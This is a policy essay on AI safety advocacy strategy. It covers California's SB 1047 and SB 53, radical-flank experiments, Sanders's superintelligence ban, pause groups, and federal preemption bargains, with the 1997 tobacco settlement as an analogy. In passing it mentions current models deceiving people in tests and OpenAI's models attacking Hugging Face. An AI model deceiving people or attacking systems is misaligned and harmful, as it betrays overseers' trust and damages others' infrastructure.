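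The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also announced that Li and two other scholars would help the state work out a better approach. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and in July he added disclosure duties based on the report. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It did not include the earlier bill's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

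### Whether the first bill helped the second

Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, worked on the campaigns for both SB 1047 and SB 53. She argued in a May 2026 interview that the failure of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. Through SB 1047, legislators got used to the idea of regulating frontier models, Encode built a working relationship with Wiener's office, and very different groups learned to campaign together. The bill also caught the attention of Newsom, who said it had "created its own weather system", and the experts he appointed supplied the core of SB 53. Revanur added that experienced safety advocates in the negotiations helped extend SB 53 to models that companies use only internally.

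The link through the expert group is the best documented of these, since Newsom announced the group on the day of the veto and SB 53 followed its advice. The effect on legislators is harder to see. The state Senate approved the final text of SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and that of SB 53 by 29 to 8, so its support hardly changed. Supporters instead had to win over Newsom, and they asked him for much less in SB 53.

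Writing two months after the veto, Leicht thought the bill had left behind "a galvanized opposition", whose members now knew each other and knew which arguments worked. Revanur and Leicht could both be right, because she is describing one state law and he is describing every later fight. In Sacramento, opposition to SB 53 was milder than to SB 1047, and Anthropic went from lukewarm approval to open support. The better-organised opposition appeared in Washington, with the push for a moratorium on state laws, and in elections, with Leading the Future. Their disagreement is about whether SB 1047 was worth the opposition it provoked.

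New York enacted nearly the same law less than three months after California, though no strong AI safety bill had failed there first. A failed bill in the same state was therefore not necessary, although New York's legislators could learn from California's. Lobbying records would help to test Leicht's claim. If companies that hired AI lobbyists to fight SB 1047 kept them on after the veto and then paid for the federal campaign, the bill probably created a lasting opposition. If most of the money arrived in 2025, when AI bills multiplied across the states, companies were probably reacting to regulation in general. Records from Newsom's office could show whether he had planned an expert group before the bill reached him. A count of the strong state bills that failed and led to nothing would also help.

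SB 1047 is weak evidence for making demands that cannot pass, because its sponsors meant it to become law and it nearly did. Only Newsom's veto stopped it. Companies negotiated over the bill, and Newsom had to explain his veto, because both took it seriously. A bill that was sure to die in committee would not have forced him to appoint anyone.

### Radical demands and moderate groups

In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17 percent agreed. They first asked other students for two hours of counselling a week for two years. Everybody refused, but 50 percent then agreed to the zoo trip. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. Cialdini concluded that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own. Wiener's retreat from SB 1047 to SB 53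 followed this pattern, because the same senator came back asking for less. A senator who refuses a ban proposed by one group has no similar reason to accept audits proposed by another.

When a movement's extreme and moderate demands come from different groups, researchers call the more extreme group a "radical flank". They disagree about whether it makes the moderates look reasonable or discredits the whole movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about two organisations in the same movement. The description of the first varied, but everyone read the same description of the second, a moderate one.

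The first experiment, on animal rights, varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately so that the researchers could distinguish the effect of a radical agenda from that of radical tactics. Some participants read that the group wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others that it wanted to end the eating of animals. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The second experiment did the same for climate change. The moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

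Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 in the second, which used a different scale. Both effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it reduced support for the group that held it. In the first experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its goal was to end the eating of animals, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused.

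A group that campaigns for a ban on some kinds of AI through petitions, bills and peaceful protests has a radical agenda and ordinary tactics. If the results carry over, it would lose support and do little to help the groups asking for audits. Few campaigners would want to fix this with violent tactics, and *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three other experiments in which such tactics lowered support for the cause itself.

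The evidence on radical flanks is also inconsistent. In two experiments with fake newspaper articles, *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British dispute about university catering, but only lowered support for the radicals in an American dispute about fracking. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made a contrast between the groups more likely, because participants read about one group straight after the other. Nor did anybody try to persuade participants that the two groups were really one, as an industry fighting regulation has good reason to do. None of these experiments involved AI or legislators, whose view of what counts as moderate may differ from the public's.

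### The bill to ban superintelligence

The largest demand in American AI policy came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, in the autumn of 2026. In August he had urged the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter to pause AI development, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On 3 September he and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

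The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale. The text they introduced on 23 September is narrower, covering only systems that beat humans at most tasks or that could, through a plan of their own, wipe out humanity or strip it of power (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would also have to pause work at once on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and had written its rules, so slow hiring would prolong it. After that, developers would need a charter from the department, which amounts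 to licensing.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. Researchers have seen current models deceive in tests, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the department interpreted that phrase. People who violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

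*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. Voters tell pollsters they want almost every AI safety measure, though, and Cappelletti still thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

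Other safety groups were less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit, but he did not endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders two weeks after the announcement, and their minimum demands included neither a pause nor a ban. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, opposed the bill as a threat to medical progress and productivity.

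Some of the coolness predates the bill. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data center construction until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* dismissed the proposal as a "messaging bill" that never defined "safe", and described catastrophic risk as a minor concern in the coalition behind it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" because China would move faster. Moderates worry that radicals will discredit them, and a Sanders adviser, Faiz Shakir, attacked the credibility of established safety groups directly by accusing them of "coziness" with AI development.

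It is too early to say whether the superintelligence bill made new ideas discussable. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, argued in the 1990s that politicians choose from the range of policies that voters find acceptable, so advocates should try to move that range, now called the Overton window. On superintelligence, voters seem to have moved before politicians did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute was also calling for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and strong public support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories to that call from the left and the right, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000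 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* shows how quickly others joined. Towns and counties had also been passing temporary bans on data centers since August 2025, seven months before Sanders proposed a national one.

Sanders may still have affected other politicians. In a letter published on 19 November 2026, two weeks after the midterms, Senator Hickenlooper suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, a narrower version of Sanders's idea. But the summer's hacks and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic could equally have prompted him. According to Common Dreams, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders and Casar announced theirs. It would produce voluntary standards for AI agents. The ban cannot have inspired this bill, though it might have made the bill look modest. Better evidence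 would be senators who rejected the ban later citing it as a reason to support compulsory testing.

### Groups with one demand

Some groups ask only for a pause or a ban. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop companies from training the most powerful models until they can do so safely and under democratic control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, also wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system want what people want. If they are right, audits and reports would not prevent a disaster, and a licence would permit the work that causes it.

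A single demand has practical advantages too. Supporters know what counts as winning, and opponents cannot satisfy them with a weaker law. Organisers can also choose a demand that suits a particular audience. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, Michaël Trazzi explains that he planned his "Stop the AI Race" protest around a pause that AI company leaders and employees might accept, rather than trying to draw the largest possible crowd. Some employees later endorsed the Sanders bill, which suggests that such an audience exists.

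Drawing crowds is harder than winning support in polls. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, attracted about 300 people. The next month, the Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It found that reading about human extinction motivated people to act less than reading about any other AI harm tested, while reading about environmental damage motivated them most. A poll in which two thirds of voters support a ban is therefore weak evidence of how many would ring a senator to demand one.

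For these groups, though, the main argument is honesty. In *A Case for Courage* (2025), Soares urged people to state their fears about AI plainly, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. An official who hears only about reporting deadlines will reasonably assume that reporting deadlines can manage the danger. The crowding-out experiments on carbon taxes offer some evidence for this argument, since support for the strong measure recovered once people learned how little the weak one would achieve.

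But the argument applies only to people who believe that nothing less than a ban would work, and many safety advocates don't believe that. It also covers what people say, not what they campaign for, so a group can press for audits while telling every senator it meets that audits will not be enough. The Future of Life Institute does roughly this, since it called for a prohibition and also signed the September letter. Honesty also rules out demanding a ban only to make audits look moderate. That is a bluff, and officials who discover it will discount the next demand.

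Critics object that pause campaigns use up credibility that other safety groups need. Leicht's argument about early warnings supports this, since officials may not distinguish between groups that describe frightening scenarios. The partisan risk is larger. If a ban becomes known as a progressive cause, Republicans who might have supported testing could come to see all AI safety law as progressive too.

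Neither harm is visible yet. A week after Sanders announced his bill, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were still negotiating over their own, and news reports attributed the collapse of those talks to other causes. A group loses credibility by making a wrong prediction, not simply by making a demand. If a group says superintelligence will kill everyone within three years and that doesn't happen, its credibility will be seriously damaged, and so may that of any group officials confuse with it. Some prominent researchers at AI companies now give similar warnings, so it would be hard to blame pause campaigners alone if the warnings proved false.

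Whether a pause campaign takes resources from other groups also depends on where its volunteers and money come from. The other groups lose nothing if its volunteers and donors would otherwise do nothing about AI, but if the same few foundations fund them all, protests compete with lobbying for money. Moderate groups can reduce the risk to their credibility by saying publicly where they differ, as the Alliance for Secure AI did on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.

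## Accepting a partial bargain or holding out

Eventually a lawmaker offers a campaign part of what it has asked for and wants a concession in return. In American AI policy, that concession is usually preemption. Congress would put safety duties on frontier developers, and the states would lose some of their power to regulate them. The campaign can take the offer or hold out for a better one. In June 2026 this choice divided people who agreed about the danger and wanted much the same federal rules.

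### Why preemption is the price

Technology companies say one national rulebook would cost them less than fifty state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding such laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

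The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI as a whole. King warns that contradictory state rules could force a company to build separate products for different states. But Bullock describes the disclosure rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so one set of documents can largely satisfy all three. Companies probably worry more about future state laws than about these.

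For about a year, supporters of preemption tried to get it without giving much in return. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws and negotiators kept a similar ban out of the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

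Leicht proposed a trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, a few months after the moratorium vote. Congress would pass narrow but demanding rules for frontier models and preempt state laws on a somewhat wider range of subjects. He thought a federal copy of SB 53 would be too little to win over safety groups, and that the deal would need at least some light testing before release. He also wanted the two sides to start in private, because a safety group that publicly offered to bargain would anger its allies and, if the deal failed, get nothing in return.

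### From the Great American AI Act to the SAFE AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a trade in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether their precautions were adequate. According to Trahan's office, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Employees punished for reporting violations of federal AI law could get their jobs back, with double back pay.

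In exchange, the draft would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. State laws on the use of AI would have survived, as would general laws such as those on negligence.

Some commentators thought the clause would reach only the three state frontier laws. Bullock expected courts to read it more widely, because they tend to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which was a federal matter. Similarly, a state rule on children's chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could meet it only by retraining their models. Bullock was surer that the draft would displace a Texas ban on building systems intended to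 produce child sexual abuse material. Those side effects gave child-safety groups a reason to fight a bill about catastrophic risk.

The draft's preemption clause drew immediate criticism. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause.

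On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It sorted developers into three tiers. Every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to report on new models and serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to adopt a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and join a federal register. Only the very largest would have to retain a verifier. The Act cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, required developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed, and added an emergency power to suspend a model.

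The preemption clause became permanent but narrower, covering only transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk and expressly protecting state laws on minors. It bars "new substantive obligations", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, so it is unclear how much of those laws would survive. Because nothing tied the ban on state rules to the federal disclosure rules, the ban might remain even if a court struck down the disclosure rules. The bill also dropped the whistleblower section and the money for CAISI.

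Many critics softened their opposition. King reports that Bullock, who had called the June draft net-negative, now said the bill was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, backed it, according to the announcement in Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases, although it also signed the September letter telling senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, made the case for a partial bargain in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He called the bill "not perfect" but said the country needed one that could "actually pass this Congress", though the bill never left committee.

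In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

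Two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, preemption largely disappeared from the leading proposals. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that keeps any state law more protective than the federal one. She says it would also give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers, make companies report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published their outline the same day. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs).

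By 4 December the SAFE AI Act was a full discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills now under discussion. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company used or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders, and let CAISI limit how fast a company may increase its models' abilities.

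| Text | Main federal duties | Effect on state laws | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed verifiers, whistleblower protection, CAISI funding | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Three tiers of duties, emergency orders | Bars new state duties on three subjects, permanently | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
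| Anthropic's draft, October | Unlicensed evaluators; a court must agree before officials block a model | Overrides some; wording under revision | Not introduced |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Embedded evaluators, near-miss reports, corrective orders | Keeps stronger state laws | None yet |
| SAFE AI Act, November–December | Government testers and standards, power to block release, liability | Keeps stronger state laws | Maloy |
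| MONITOR Act, December | Official approval before release | Keeps stronger state laws | None |

### Have the offers improved?

Opposing the June draft made sense if later offers would be better, if state laws would protect people in the meantime, and if blocking a bill would do the campaign little harm. Leicht thinks the safety groups were consciously betting that more state laws and rising public concern would keep improving the offers.

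Before the midterms, Leicht himself forecast the reverse. He expected safety groups to lose influence as voters noticed AI. The groups hoped to stay in a broad alliance and get a few clauses into other people's bills. But sponsors drop clauses in the last days of a negotiation, and Leicht doubted that a union would risk a jobs bill to save a paragraph on CAISI. Even if the super PAC Leading the Future could not defeat a popular child safety bill, it could get the clauses on frontier AI removed, because few voters would notice.

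So far the bills have moved toward what the safety groups wanted. All three December bills are about catastrophic risk, and each goes further than the July bill. Trahan writes that the July bill's requirements once felt like the best she could hope for in a Republican Congress, and "now, they are table stakes". Holding out doesn't fully explain this change, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, and Democrats won an election. But the holdouts had bet that events of this kind would happen.

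Nearly all the improvement is on the Democratic side, though. Every text with senior Republican or industry support would displace state laws. Stan reported that this was also true of the one Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The three bills that keep stronger state laws have one Republican sponsor among them. Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but that Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill. Democrats now ask for much more, and it is not clear that Republicans will accept any more than they would have in July.

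Holding out for a better bill also means waiting for it to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, the testing regime would start around the end of 2028.

### Do state laws cover the gap?

California, New York and Illinois already require most of what the July bill asked of large developers, so some critics thought the federal version added little. Bullock disagrees, mainly because of the powers officials would have after a law passes. Illinois officials have no explicit power to write rules for auditors, whereas the June draft told CAISI to write rules on their independence, qualifications and minimum checks. It also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California cannot do that, so Elon Musk's xAI complies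 with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework.

Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious security danger, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, and it cannot build the staff and expertise in a few days. He expects that without a statute, officials will improvise, as they did when they cut off Fable and Mythos in June.

ARI's best reply was the familiar argument that the state rules would end years before private verifiers could replace them. Carson made it in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and also objected that the developer would still decide, based on its own weighing of costs and benefits, whether to release a risky model. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill and works on this kind of auditing, asked Congress to leave state laws alone until the federal replacements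 were ready (Capitol Releases).

Bullock himself makes the strongest defence of state law. He cares less about existing state laws than about those that states would pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks will be harder to deny. States have found AI laws far easier to pass than Congress has, so a federal bargain in 2026 could lock in a 2026 standard while the technology advanced. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which the federal law displaces only state laws on the subjects it regulates.

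The state laws are less secure than they would have to be for the holdouts' argument to work. The Justice Department has a task force to challenge them, and a future Congress could attach a ban on them to a must-pass bill. Still, they have survived every attempt to remove them since 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad new AI law this year even though the computer industry association asked for a veto.

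### What the advertisements cost

In the week the June draft came out, ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions. They linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He accepts that the draft would probably have failed anyway. But he worries that politicians who care about AI safety and disagree with the coalition on privacy or copyright have now seen what happened to a colleague who tried to compromise, and may decide to avoid the subject.

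The record since June gives him limited support. All six members who put their names to the draft also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, so the backlash drove none of them away. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only those six, which could mean that the fight scared off new supporters or that most members ignored the bill. Trahan adopted the federal floor her critics had demanded. Perhaps the advertisements worked, but more likely she was responding to several pressures at once, including the 200 state legislators and an election that removed the need to satisfy a Republican majority.

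Any lasting harm would be hard to see because it would consist of offers that are never made. Those offers would probably have come from Republicans, who have more to lose by joining Democrats on regulation. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner and made large concessions to get one. If he concludes that safety groups will fight any bill he can support, the next Republican sponsor will be harder to find, and no strong bill can get through the Senate without Republican votes.

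### When to accept

The disagreement can be put as a rule. Let V be the value of the deal on offer, after subtracting the state laws it would displace. Let W be the value of a better deal, and q the chance that the better deal becomes law. S is the value of existing state laws if it never does, and L is the loss from going without federal rules while the campaign waits. The campaign should accept if

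V > qW + (1 − q)S − L

With the invented values V = 10, W = 20, S = 4 and L = 2, the right-hand side is 16q + 2, which is more than 10 only if q is above 0.5. So holding out for a deal twice as good is better here only if that deal has a more than even chance of passing.

The threshold depends heavily on the other estimates. Someone who agrees with Bullock about the state laws of 2027 to 2029 might raise S to 8, and then holding out is better if q is above one third. Someone who expects dangerous models very soon might raise L to 6, and then q must be above three quarters. Two people can therefore read the same vote counts and reach opposite conclusions about the same bill.

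q is the chance that the House, 60 senators and Trump agree to a better deal, so counting bills can mislead. The December texts raise the chance that someone will offer such a deal. But Everett and Gold reported that bipartisan Senate talks had already stalled by late September over a bill that did include preemption. I would put q for a strong bill with a federal floor well below a half in 2027, unless an incident changes Republican minds.

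Accepting a deal doesn't make it law. If a campaign endorses a bill that then dies, it can go back to waiting, so the rule still shows which outcome is better, but the choice to endorse matters much less. If q is 0.3, waiting is worth 6.8 and the deal is worth 10. An endorsement that raises the deal's chance of passing by five percentage points is therefore worth only 5% of the 3.2 difference, or 0.16. Losing the trust of unions and child-safety groups could easily outweigh that gain, so on these numbers it was reasonable for ARI not to endorse the June draft. The same arithmetic counts against spending heavily to defeat a bill that, in Leicht's words, was "never going to pass anyway", unless the aim was to change the next version.

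Better terms would also raise V. Delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect would answer Carson's objection about timing, and limiting it to the subjects the federal law regulates would answer Bullock's. Neither change should trouble companies much if all they want is a single set of rules. An expiry date, which the June draft included, would be a bigger concession for them, but it would keep a mistake from becoming permanent. Congress could also provide that the ban on state rules ends if a court strikes down the federal ones.

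Nobody is offering the July trade now. It will probably return in 2027, when the sponsors of a bill with a floor are a few votes short and a Republican senator asks for preemption in exchange for his vote.

### The tobacco settlement of 1997

Health campaigners faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Around 40 American states had sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and in June 1997 the companies agreed to a national settlement that Congress would have to put into law. They would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up much of their advertising, and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall by set amounts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate cigarettes but could not eliminate nicotine for at least 12 years. In return, the companies would be protected from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, and there would be a yearly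 limit on what they paid to people who sued them.

The health groups split over the deal. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the negotiations, and the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association were willing to work from the result. The American Lung Association rejected any protection from lawsuits for the tobacco companies, as did former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and former FDA commissioner David Kessler, two of the most trusted people in the field. The opponents had good reason to think they could get a better deal, because the FDA had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, a federal judge had largely upheld the claim, and damaging company documents were coming out in court.

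For a while the offers did improve. In April 1998 the Senate Commerce Committee voted 19 to 1 for a bill by John McCain that would have required tobacco companies to pay $516 billion and given the FDA stronger powers. The companies then withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements against it. On the floor, senators removed the limit on lawsuits and added unrelated tax cuts and drug programmes. On 17 June the bill got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 it needed.

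In November 1998, 46 states settled with the tobacco companies without Congress, for about $206 billion over 25 years. The companies gave up billboards and cartoon characters, but the FDA got no new power, and the companies faced no penalties tied to teenage smoking. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the FDA had never had the authority it had claimed. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, 12 years after the original offer.

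Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the tobacco-control movement threw away a historic chance by refusing to compromise. Later events strengthen his case. The FDA turned out not to have the power that opponents of compromise thought it already had, and smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year while they waited.

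Holding out can also be defended. Congress would have rewritten the 1997 deal before passing it, so nobody turned down a finished law. The states got a good part of the money and the advertising limits without giving up private lawsuits. The 2009 law didn't shield the companies from those lawsuits either, and it left states free to restrict sales more strictly than federal law does. Smoking among high-school students fell from 36 percent in 1997 to about 20 percent in 2009 without FDA regulation, partly because prices rose. The FDA has also used its power slowly. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes only in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

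The two readings differ on how much harm each year of waiting did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 1997 offer was worth 10, the 2009 law was worth 20, and each year of waiting did harm worth 1. After the 12-year wait, the later law was worth only 8, and the campaigners should have accepted the offer even if they had been certain of getting the law. If the state settlement and higher prices halved the yearly harm, the later law was worth 14, and holding out was right. I find the second reading slightly more convincing for tobacco, because so much of the benefit arrived by other routes. It is a weaker guide for AI. The 12-year delay in tobacco regulation did a great deal of harm at a fairly steady rate, whereas advocates of frontier rules fear a single catastrophe that no later law could undo.

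The opponents' worst mistake was about S, not q, because they treated the FDA's claim as secure and then lost it in court. State AI laws face a similar risk while the Justice Department is looking for ones to challenge, so a campaign that holds out in 2027 should keep some money to defend them.
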